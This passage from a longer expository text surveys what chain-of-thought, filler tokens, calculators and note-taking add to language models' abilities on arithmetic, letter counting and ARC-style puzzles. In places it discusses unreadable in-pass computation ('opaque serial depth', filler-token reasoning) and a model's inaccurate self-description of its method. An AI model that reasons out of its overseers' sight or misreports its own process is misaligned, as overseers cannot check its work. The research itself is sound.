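Writing out steps might help because the steps contain useful intermediate results, or just because they give the model more passes in which to calculate. Wei and colleagues tested this by having the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. The model did no better than when it answered directly, which suggested that the content of the steps mattered. The same test had a different result on later models.

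### What fits into one pass

Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what written steps add. Their results concern the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and describe which problems it could solve if someone chose its weights perfectly. In one pass, a transformer can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, and writing out steps lets it do more in sequence.

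The precise versions compare transformers with circuits made of simple gates. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow with the input's length, but no faster than some power of it. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

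Some problems seem to need more layers as the input grows. Suppose someone shuffles five cups hundreds of times and asks where each cup ended up. A person can easily follow the shuffles one by one by keeping a note of the current order, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't do one shuffle per layer when there are more shuffles than layers. Theorists generally assume, without proof, that many problems in P (those an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable, or polynomial, number of steps) lie outside TC⁰.

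William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little and, under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, still can't tell whether one point in a network of one-way streets is reachable from another. If the steps grow in proportion to the length, it gains real power on sequential problems. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). The proof allows the precision of the network's internal numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

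Li and colleagues assume less precision in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They keep the number of layers and the number of bits per value constant, and let the list of numbers that represents each token grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. Roughly, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time, and each pass only has to look up that gate's inputs. When they trained transformers, chains of thought greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks such as combining shuffles and repeated squaring, especially in networks with few layers.

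A transformer with no limit on its number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by using the tokens it writes to record the machine's state and memory.

Multiplication is in TC⁰, which means it can be done in a fixed number of layers. All the digit products can be calculated in parallel, and majority gates can add them and handle the carries. Models' mistakes in multiplication therefore don't by themselves show that a single pass is too shallow. Under the stricter assumptions of Li and colleagues, a single pass can add arbitrarily long numbers but can't multiply them. Neither result applies directly to four-digit numbers, since a large enough network can handle any problem of a fixed size. The results also don't establish whether training would find the right weights.

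### What ordinary training doesn't teach

Bai and colleagues show that a very small network can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but that ordinary training doesn't teach it to. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 problems. It read one digit per token and wrote the ones digit first, so no digit depended on carries from digits it had yet to write.

After ordinary training on questions and answers, the network got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the complete products. It quickly learned the ones, the tens and the ten millions, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the thousands through the millions. A twelve-layer network stopped improving at the same point. Size may help eventually, since a two-billion-weight model that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned earlier levelled off at 95%.

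Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer network differently, starting with the working included in every training example. In each round they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The trained network solved new problems with 100% accuracy without writing down any steps.

To see what had changed, they altered one digit of a question at a time and measured which digits of the answer were affected. The middle digits of the answer depended on all the relevant digits of the question in the successful network, but only on some of them in the failed one. The successful network's first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products it needed. A simple probe also recovered the "Total" column of the table above much more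 accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

So the researchers tried a more direct remedy. They again trained the network without any working, but also made it predict that total for every digit of the answer. Accuracy reached 99%.

The failed and successful networks had the same design, input format and test, and neither had room to write out intermediate steps, so better equipment at test time would be a poor explanation of the difference. The failed network lacked the ability because of how the researchers had trained it. However, the remedy required someone who already knew which intermediate result mattered, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to this task.

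*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the middle digits are hard only because researchers write the numbers in a single line, which separates digits that have to be combined. If the products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, every step involves only neighbours, and a network with just 321 weights is enough. This is good evidence that the single-line layout makes multiplication harder to learn. However, the grid already contains much of the school method, so its designer deserves some of the credit for the answers. Bai and colleagues also got 100% accuracy with the digits still in a line.

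### Answering without written steps

Researchers can measure what larger models do without a chain of thought by forbidding them to write one. Ryan Greenblatt published such measurements in December 2025 in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. The prompt included ten example problems, each with only the final answer. Where this was possible, Greenblatt also started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to give the number next.

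Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on three well-known sets of competition problems without writing out any working, and its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were, which suggests it had memorised the answers. Greenblatt therefore put together 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, such as Hungarian school competitions. One is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs.

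Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these problems when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. A tester who allowed only immediate answers would have missed about half of the problems it could solve.

Greenblatt also repeated the old experiment with dots. A few earlier studies had tested such *filler tokens*, which carry no information about the problem. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a study from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that researchers could train a model to use filler tokens on a narrow task, and cautioned that failures in models of that time might not carry over to larger ones.

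The caution was justified, because Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem. Rows of dots and lorem ipsum text worked about equally well, as did repeating the problem five times. The gain was larger on generated arithmetic, where filler raised accuracy from 47% to 59%. These problems were expressions such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where "//" means divide and round down.

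A reader suggested that the longer prompt might help only by signaling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this by telling the model it would get filler and then leaving it out, and the score was 45.8%, almost exactly the original figure. When the model was told that the numbers were distractors but still received them, the score stayed at 51%. So the tokens themselves raised the score.

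*Reading Between the Dots*, a 2026 conference paper, examined how this works in two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It transplanted the internal values stored at the filler positions for one question into another, and the models' answers swapped accordingly, which is causal evidence that the models were computing at those positions. Greenblatt's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that filler and repetition also help beyond arithmetic, with questions that require two facts in a row.

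Testing a model with filler separates the effect of extra computation from that of useful content, at least partly. Filler gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but it doesn't let the model feed a result back in at the bottom layer, as a written intermediate result does. For Opus 4.5, filler closed about 6 points of the 45-point gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing, and lengthening the filler from 300 numbers to 3,000 didn't help further. Most of the benefit of a chain of thought must therefore come from the results in it and the longer sequence of calculations they make possible.

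Filler can also lower a model's score. On the generated arithmetic, it cut the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Several models, including GPT-4.1, gained nothing from filler on either set of problems. A tester who tries only filler or only repetition could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Newer models need written steps less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a report from September 2026, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly the same set of competition problems and told it to produce the answer as the first token of its reply. Astra solved 77%. Adding 500 filler tokens raised its score by 12 percentage points, to about the level Opus 4.5 had reached nine months earlier with thousands of tokens of reasoning. On GSM1k, a set of school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, Astra scored 97% without any working.

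The report also estimates how long a task Astra can do in this way, measured by the time a person would need. Its best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for maths. This estimate is much less reliable than the test scores. Astra did so well on the existing tasks that the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. This lowered the central estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes.

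It is also unclear how much calculation Astra does in one pass. The researchers saw no hidden reasoning tokens in their runs. But in September 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, discussed rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. If so, the usual assumption of a fixed and fairly small number of layers would be misleading. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that would cover both looped and ordinary transformers: the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can do without passing through anything people can read, such as a written step.

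### How models add, and how they describe it

A model can give a correct answer without using the method taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of several openly available models that do arithmetic. They found many individual neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as the result falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fit. The models got sums right when enough of these rules of thumb favoured the correct answer, and the researchers found no general procedure or memorised table. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, by contrast, found models that represent numbers as positions on circles and add them by something like trigonometry. The two accounts may describe different aspects of the same calculation.

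Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95.

These same two shortcuts work on the digits at either end of the answer to a long multiplication. They cover the whole answer to a two-digit sum but leave out the middle digits of 4,738 × 6,295, which may partly explain why models can be so good at small sums and so bad at large products.

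When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had actually used a different method. The description presumably came from the many explanations of addition in its training text, while the method it used developed because it predicted answers well. People also give confident but wrong accounts of how they reached a judgement, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model can't add. It does mean testers can't find out how a model solved a problem by asking it.

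In the 2025 paper *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zheng Zhang goes further, arguing that language models often state correct principles without reliably applying them, a problem Zhang calls "computational split-brain syndrome". A model that can recite long multiplication but still gets the product wrong would be an example. Zhang attributes the problem to the models' architecture, which on this account separates processing instructions from carrying out actions. If Zhang is right, better equipment won't help much, because the models lack the ability to follow a procedure.

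Many models did get sums wrong that they could work out in steps, but the evidence suggests that the architecture doesn't make this unavoidable, at least for arithmetic. Two-layer transformers can learn four-digit multiplication perfectly, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a 500-question arithmetic test without writing anything down. When models do write out their steps, they carry out the procedure they describe, which often doubles their scores.

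A narrower version of Zhang's claim holds. A model that isn't allowed to write out its steps can fail to apply rules it can state. When Astra had to answer immediately, it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku with arithmetic, though it can almost certainly state the rules of both. A person solving a sudoku without a pencil would have the same trouble. Whether models can reliably carry out a procedure over thousands of written steps is a separate question, best known from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

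### Is a chain of thought a peripheral?

The argument for calling written steps a peripheral is that the model's weights are the same with or without them. Wei and colleagues raised a model's score from 18% to 57% by having it write out steps, without changing the model, which fits the comparison with a student's pen and paper. Later models strengthen the comparison. If Astra can solve in one pass problems that took Opus 4.5 pages of writing, the pages start to seem like a convenience that a stronger system can do without.

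One argument against treating written steps as a missing peripheral is that the model has to produce them itself. Like a student working on paper, it chooses what to write, and a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Replacing the steps with filler tokens provides only a small part of the benefit. In theory, written steps also extend the range of problems a transformer can solve from TC⁰ to P, so they are part of how it computes, as the tape is for a Turing machine. An ordinary peripheral would only reveal an ability that was already complete.

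The training experiment by Bai and colleagues is the best reason to side with the second view. Their network wrote out its working at the start of training and did equivalent work internally by the end. The network did the work in both cases, so it would be odd to call it a mere aid when written out but cognition when done internally.

The two cases are easier to reconcile if we separate the space a model has for writing from what it writes there. The space is a peripheral because a harness can grant or remove it, and a model that fails without it may still have the ability to do the sum. The steps are part of the model's cognition. If a model has plenty of space but gets the wrong product because it writes that 7 × 9 is 56, that is a failure of cognition. If the prompt lays out the method, the tester deserves part of the credit for a correct answer, so Kojima's single-sentence prompt was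 a fairer test than eight worked examples.

Evaluators who want to know whether a model can solve a problem should let it write as much as it likes. If they want to know what it can work out without leaving a readable trace, they should forbid writing and supply filler. The figure to start from in that case is Astra's 77%, with the extra 12 points added.

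## When a program does the calculation, whose ability is it?

A model that can write out its working can also write a program and have a computer do the arithmetic. The model and the computer then produce the answer together, so a tester who wants to know what the model can do has to work out how much of the answer came from the model.

### How a model calls a tool

Suppose the question is again 4,738 × 6,295, and the harness has put a description of a calculator into the model's context window, with the tool's name and the input it accepts. The model writes a request containing the multiplication. The harness runs the calculation and adds the result, 29,825,710, to the text the model reads on its next pass. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes this general procedure.

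When a model uses a calculator, the calculator does the arithmetic, but the model still has to decide that it needs one, choose the right calculation, write the request in a valid format and interpret the result. The model can fail at any of these steps, and a better calculator wouldn't prevent those failures.

### Setting up a sum and carrying it out

In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) made an early and unusually clear attempt to separate the model's share of the work from the computer's. They gave school maths problems from GSM8K to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and had it answer immediately, reason in words, or write a short Python program that ordinary software then ran. They used the program's output as the final answer, without passing it back to the model.

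Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

| How Codex answered | Original problems solved | Large-number problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning in words | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

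One of the problems shows where the difference comes from. A bag has a 5% discount, and the task is to work out what you pay given the marked price. For a price of $140, Codex, reasoning in words, correctly wrote that you pay 95% of the price, which is $133. For a price of $3,921,772.0722, it again wrote that you pay 95%, but gave the answer as $3,730,654.0682, nearly $5,000 more than the correct figure of about $3,725,683. Codex set up both calculations correctly and only got the second multiplication wrong. Python would have done that multiplication correctly. A tester who saw only the answers might wrongly conclude that the model understood discounts on cheap bags but not on expensive ones.

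Large numbers sometimes led Codex to set up the problem incorrectly, too. In another problem, a shopper buys three baskets of green food and three of red, with $2 off each red basket. With small numbers, Codex correctly took off 3 × 2 = $6. When the green baskets cost $9,412,763 each, it took off 18 × 2, confusing the price of a red basket with the number of baskets, an error that a calculator would not have prevented.

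Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of solutions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16, so they attributed the failures mainly to arithmetic. The scores allow a rough check. With large numbers, Codex's score fell by 42.5 percentage points when it reasoned in words and by 10.8 when it wrote programs. Python doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so the smaller drop must come mostly from badly written programs. If large numbers interfere with setting up the problem equally in words and in code, arithmetic mistakes caused about three quarters of the larger drop.

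The harder problems have some faults. Gao and colleagues worked out most of the new answers by rerunning Codex's own programs with the new numbers. This may bias the results slightly in the programs' favor, although the researchers checked 25 by hand and found them all correct. Some questions also stopped making sense, such as one about a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, 9,318,738 of them red. Neither fault seems big enough to explain a gap of 38 points.

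They also had Codex write the program as before but work out the answer itself, without Python. Its score on the original problems fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. Gao and colleagues concluded that models of the time could specify a plan but not carry it out. This goes too far, because the same model solved 65.6% of the problems when it reasoned in words. A program contains names such as "total_toys" where a written solution would contain intermediate results, so Codex had to do the whole calculation at the end without those results.

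Other changes lowered the score even though Python still did the calculating. When the program had to be a single expression, such as 5 + 2 + 2, Codex solved 47.8% of the problems. When the worked examples in its prompt used single letters instead of descriptive names like "bagel_cost", it solved 59%. Variable names don't affect Python's calculations, so that loss came from the model, which evidently set up problems better when it could label the quantities.

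A tool can make a weak model look worse. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of the problems when it reasoned in words but 8.6% when it wrote programs, presumably because it was bad at writing code, which made using Python an extra task demand.

The credit in PAL therefore divides fairly cleanly between the model, which set up the problem, and Python, which did the arithmetic. A high score with Python is good evidence that a model can turn a word problem into the right calculations, but no evidence that it can do those calculations itself.

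### Choosing when to call

A model with a calculator still has to use it when necessary. Earlier studies had people or a strong model decide which questions required a tool, but a sum that is hard for one model may be easy for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted the tool as necessary for that model if any of its answers was wrong. Then they provided the tool and checked whether the model called it.

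They tested four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 4,000 arithmetic problems, and the models chose wrongly whether to use a calculator on between 26.5% and 54.0% of them. The models made different kinds of mistakes. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on only a quarter of the problems where it needed it. Qwen3-8B called it on three quarters of the problems where it needed it, but also called it on 38% of the whole set when it could already do the problem. On factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-8B's more common mistake was to answer without searching.

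A missing calculator call is more serious than an unnecessary one, because it can produce a wrong answer that a tester blames on the model's arithmetic. An unnecessary call wastes time and money. The definition of needing help is strict, since it includes a model that is right nine times out of ten.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that prompting was an imprecise way to correct models' bad choices about tool use. When told that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, models also made fewer of the calls they needed. For one Qwen model, each avoided call reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking models to think first about whether they needed a tool did even more damage to Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. It kept describing the call it was going to make but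 never wrote a valid request, a problem that would have looked like a failure of reasoning from the score alone.

Both teams trained probes on the models' internal activity and found that it often indicated whether a tool was needed, even when the model made the wrong choice. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, Sun and colleagues' probe could tell which was which 89% to 96% of the time. The figure was still 83% to 91% among tasks of medium difficulty, which suggests that the probe hadn't just learned to treat big numbers as a sign of difficulty.

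They then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, stating either that it needed a tool or that it didn't. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. But the probe was now making the decision, so some of the improvement should be attributed to it. The models in both studies are also small by late-2026 standards, and the strongest models may be much better at choosing when to use a tool.

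### Capability contortions

A tool can also hide the lack of a whole ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling yesterday's shopping list or the name of someone the user introduced last week.

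The gap is easy to miss in everyday use because developers work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds *capability contortions*, in which a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness, creating "a brittle illusion of general capability". They give two examples.

One substitute for long-term memory is a long context window. Instead of learning a company's code, the model is given all of it each time. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, overloads the model's attention and won't work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. Another substitute is *retrieval*, in which software searches a database or the web and pastes what it finds into the context. They argue that this hides the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of an updatable memory of its own experiences. They suggest that real long-term memory might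 be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

This argument makes two complaints. One is that long contexts take a lot of compute and don't scale, which could stop being true as engineering improves. The other is that a workaround isn't real memory even when it works well, which is a claim about what memory is. The objection can't be to all add-ons, since the proposed module is also an add-on. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want experience to change how the model processes information, as well as what information it has in its context.

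Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, shares the suspicion, writing that current models use context windows and retrieval "to fake persistence". Reynolds objects that the scoring penalizes the problem too lightly. With equal weights, a system that can't retain anything new loses only ten points, though it is doubtful that such a system could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

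### Can notes replace learning?

Most developers have kept improving the workarounds. The wider problem is *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats it as a matter of managing the context.

A good reason for this is that training a model on a day's work tends to cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning damages old skills. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that context and saved notes can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. If an agent produced 30,000 tokens of useful experience a day, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of it. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, context windows have been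 growing about 30-fold a year and models have been getting much better at using them, but hardware and algorithms still need to improve a lot before very long windows are affordable.

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, replies that human memory doesn't work like this. He argues that people's brains never stop changing, so "the model is the memory", and sticky notes and alarm clocks are extras. This is reasonable as biology, but aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and the question is whether notes can do the same job as memory. Sceptics think they can't, because a model that can look up a fact in its notes may still be unable to think fluently in a whole set of new concepts it never trained on.

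Notes can also lower an agent's performance. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes an experiment in which facts changed after an agent had written them down. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. The note-taking agent evidently had trouble discarding outdated facts. This is a fault in one way of keeping notes, and a system that retires old entries might avoid it.

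The dispute was still open in November 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* had earlier contrasted the views of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who both consider the missing ability a major obstacle, with those of the more hopeful Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models' inability to learn makes them less productive, though he expects superintelligence by 2030. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". However, a model could also fail at editing video because it can't see the video well, and one person's experience doesn't show which cause is responsible.

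*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Patel's site, says the leading labs are instead betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce problem-solving skills so general that the lack of continual learning stops mattering. Others are trying to change the weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and describes the new company he and Khurram Javed founded to build agents that learn continually. A more modest idea, from a comment on the post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, is to fine-tune a model on selected parts of its experience and keep the result in a removable set of extra weights, so that any damage can be undone.

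The mathematics shows that a system can reason extremely well without this faculty, but it leaves open whether notes are enough for a job that would take a person months to learn.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that the mind need not end at the skull. Its *parity principle* holds that a process in the outside world counts as part of someone's thinking if it would count as such inside the head. The philosopher Brie Gertler illustrates the view with someone who keeps a calculator clipped to her at all times and uses it consistently. The calculator may then be part of her cognitive processing.

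Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful things in a notebook that most people would remember. They argue that the notebook holds some of his beliefs, provided he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted its contents in the past. Under these conditions, an agent's own saved notes are a fair candidate for memory, but web search results are not, because the agent has never seen most of them before.

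One major objection is that the principle assumes what it sets out to prove. Someone who thinks minds stop at the skull can reverse the comparison and argue that a notebook on a shelf plainly isn't part of a mind, so a process that only does what a notebook does isn't either, wherever it happens. Anyone choosing between the two principles must already have decided whether minds can extend beyond the head.

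Testers can still learn from Clark and Chalmers that the location of a process is a poor reason to discount it. If an agent remembers something only because of a file, that doesn't settle whether it can remember. But their parity principle requires the file to do the same job as memory. Otto's notebook can give him an address, but it can't teach him to play the piano, and experiments have to show whether an agent's notes are more like the address or the piano lesson. The principle also doesn't cover whether the tool will work tomorrow, what it costs, or who is responsible if it is wrong.

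### Taking the tool away

A more practical approach is to run the same questions with and without the tool and see what the model still contributes. The average difference can hide opposite effects, since a search may correct one answer and spoil another. *CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the tool's benefit for each question and uses the estimates to train a small model to search only when it helps.

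Testers can also keep the tool and change the model. With the same Python tool, text-davinci-001 solved 8.6% of the school problems, text-davinci-003 solved 69.8% and Codex solved 72.0%. Python was equally good at arithmetic each time, so the differences came from the models. If every model had scored about the same, their success would probably have come mostly from the tool.

A faulty tool can also show what a model understands. Suppose a model is working out a sale price and its calculator reports that 95% of $140 is $1,330. A model that understands discounts should notice that the sale price is higher than the original. If a model copies the figure into its answer, it was relying on the calculator for more than arithmetic.

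To test memory, a tester could give an agent a month of work, then compare it on new tasks with a fresh copy that has no notes. Some of the tasks should depend on recorded facts and others on skill at the job. If the notes help only with the facts, the agent has a record of the month but hasn't learned the job. In Bronsdon's example, which is a test of this kind, the notes made things worse.

The tester also has to ask whether the tool will be available when people use the system. Almost anyone who runs a model on a computer can give it Python, so a score without Python is a poor measure of what that person could do with it. A model on a phone with no connection can't search the web, so a score with search would overstate what it can do there. If the tool is certain to be available and can handle the work, the missing faculty may never matter. It matters when the tool fails or the job becomes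 too big for it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect long contexts to become inadequate in this way after some weeks.

Continual learning would complicate all of these comparisons. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan points out that many testing methods assume a single model that stays the same. Testers can delete a file of notes and run the agent again, but if a month's experience has changed the agent's weights, they would need a copy saved before that month.

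## Do models fail visual and spelling puzzles because they cannot read the input?

Models used to fail at counting the letters in a word and at working out the rule behind a set of coloured grids, both of which people find easy. Researchers have wondered how much of the difficulty comes from misreading the question, which a tool such as a calculator would not fix.

### How many r's are in "strawberry"?

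OpenAI's GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says models used to miscount the r's because they receive only the tokens' numbers, not their letters. A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) cites earlier studies that recovered spellings from models' internal representations of tokens. But the model has to remember the letters instead of looking at them, like a person counting the r's in a word they have only heard.

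If that were the whole problem, separating the letters would solve it. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini on counting the a's in random strings of 10 to 20 a's and b's. Some prompts ran the letters together, so the tokenizer merged them into chunks, while others separated them with quotation marks and commas, so each letter became its own token.

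| How the letters arrived | Answered immediately | Counted in written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Run together | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| One letter per token | 50.7% | 96.8% |

Separating the letters raised GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points and having it write out the count raised it by 16, but doing both raised it by 67. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, the model scored 6.4% with neither change, 7.9% with separated letters, 2.0% with written steps and 56.1% with both. Anyone who tested the changes only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model can't count.

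*LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested the tokenization explanation on its own and rejected it. Models given ordinary English words one character at a time counted no better than before, and sometimes worse. Written reasoning helped most reliably, and with it GPT-4o solved all the counting tasks. A need for both separate letters and written reasoning may explain part of this result, but not all of it, since separate letters alone helped GPT-4o mini on the shorter strings. Xu and Ma used different models from that test, and a common word split into single letters may be unfamiliar input for a model.

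Other evidence suggests that tokens matter more for some spelling tasks than others. Uzan and Pinter tested seven models and found that the number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with success at counting a letter. Models counted less accurately when the letter occurred more often. But when they had to give a letter's position, they did worse if the letter was inside a long token. Finding positions was also much harder overall, with the models averaging 77% at counting a letter and 32% at finding its last occurrence.

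*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. Of 197 comparisons, 172 showed no clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25. Unfamiliarity can't explain those 23 results, because the models had seen the words many times and the random strings presumably never. Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces, with 1.9 letters per token instead of 3.2, which leaves less spelling to remember.

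Information about the letters can also reach the model and then get lost. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models that did little better than chance at counting letters when the answer was one, two or three. Probes could read the right count from the early and middle layers, but a few components in the last layers made the right answer less likely. The researchers traced the suppression to those components by transplanting internal values between prompts, which is stronger evidence than a probe alone. Interference inside the network therefore caused at least part of these models' failure.

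Current models can usually count the r's in "strawberry". In an informal poll on the website of the AI company Opper, Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 3, then spelled out the word to explain its answer. A model that spells a word out before answering puts its input into a more usable form, much as GPT-3.5 did when it copied out long numbers with commas. This helps only if the model does it. When ChatGPT's official account announced in April 2026 that it could count the r's in "strawberry", users found that it still got "cranberry" wrong (TechRadar, 2026). Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, describes Google's AI Overview finding P's in "Google", and doubts that tokenization is to blame, since the tokens in such common words must be very familiar. But a model can be familiar with a token without knowing its spelling, because ordinary text seldom requires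 that knowledge.

Counting can fail even when every item is easy to read. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and measured the longest row each could usually count exactly. The median was 50 items, and the highest limit they could measure was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was 317. Turning on reasoning did not change the median in 77 matched comparisons. Dai and Fan point out that a note such as "40 so far" is of little use when nothing distinguishes the fortieth "a" from the forty-first. A person could mark the page with a pencil, but a model can't. It could write out a numbered copy instead, but the two models they tested on plain copying also started making mistakes after a few hundred items. So the models may be missing a peripheral here too, but it would be a way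 to keep their place in the row, not the ability to read the letters.

### Describing the picture first

The best-known visual puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles fairly easy. AI systems did badly on them for years, and many researchers took this as evidence that machines couldn't reason.

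In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that models couldn't see the grids in ARC puzzles properly. They observed that people also find an ARC puzzle far harder when it is shown as rows of digits instead of a picture.

To separate seeing from reasoning, Wang and colleagues had a model work in two stages. In the first, it described each image in words, following instructions to focus on things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. It saw only one image at a time, so it couldn't work out the rule by comparing images and include it in a description. In the second stage, a model received all the images with their descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle. The researchers compared this with the usual method of giving the model only the images.

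The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees drawings that share some feature and others that lack it, and must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees collections of objects beside a board that may or may not light up, and must predict what the board will do with a new collection.

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
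|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles, so it could evidently get more out of the images than its direct answers suggested. The ACRE result is the weakest of the three. Its questions have three possible answers, so if each question counted separately, 34.5% is about what guessing would achieve.

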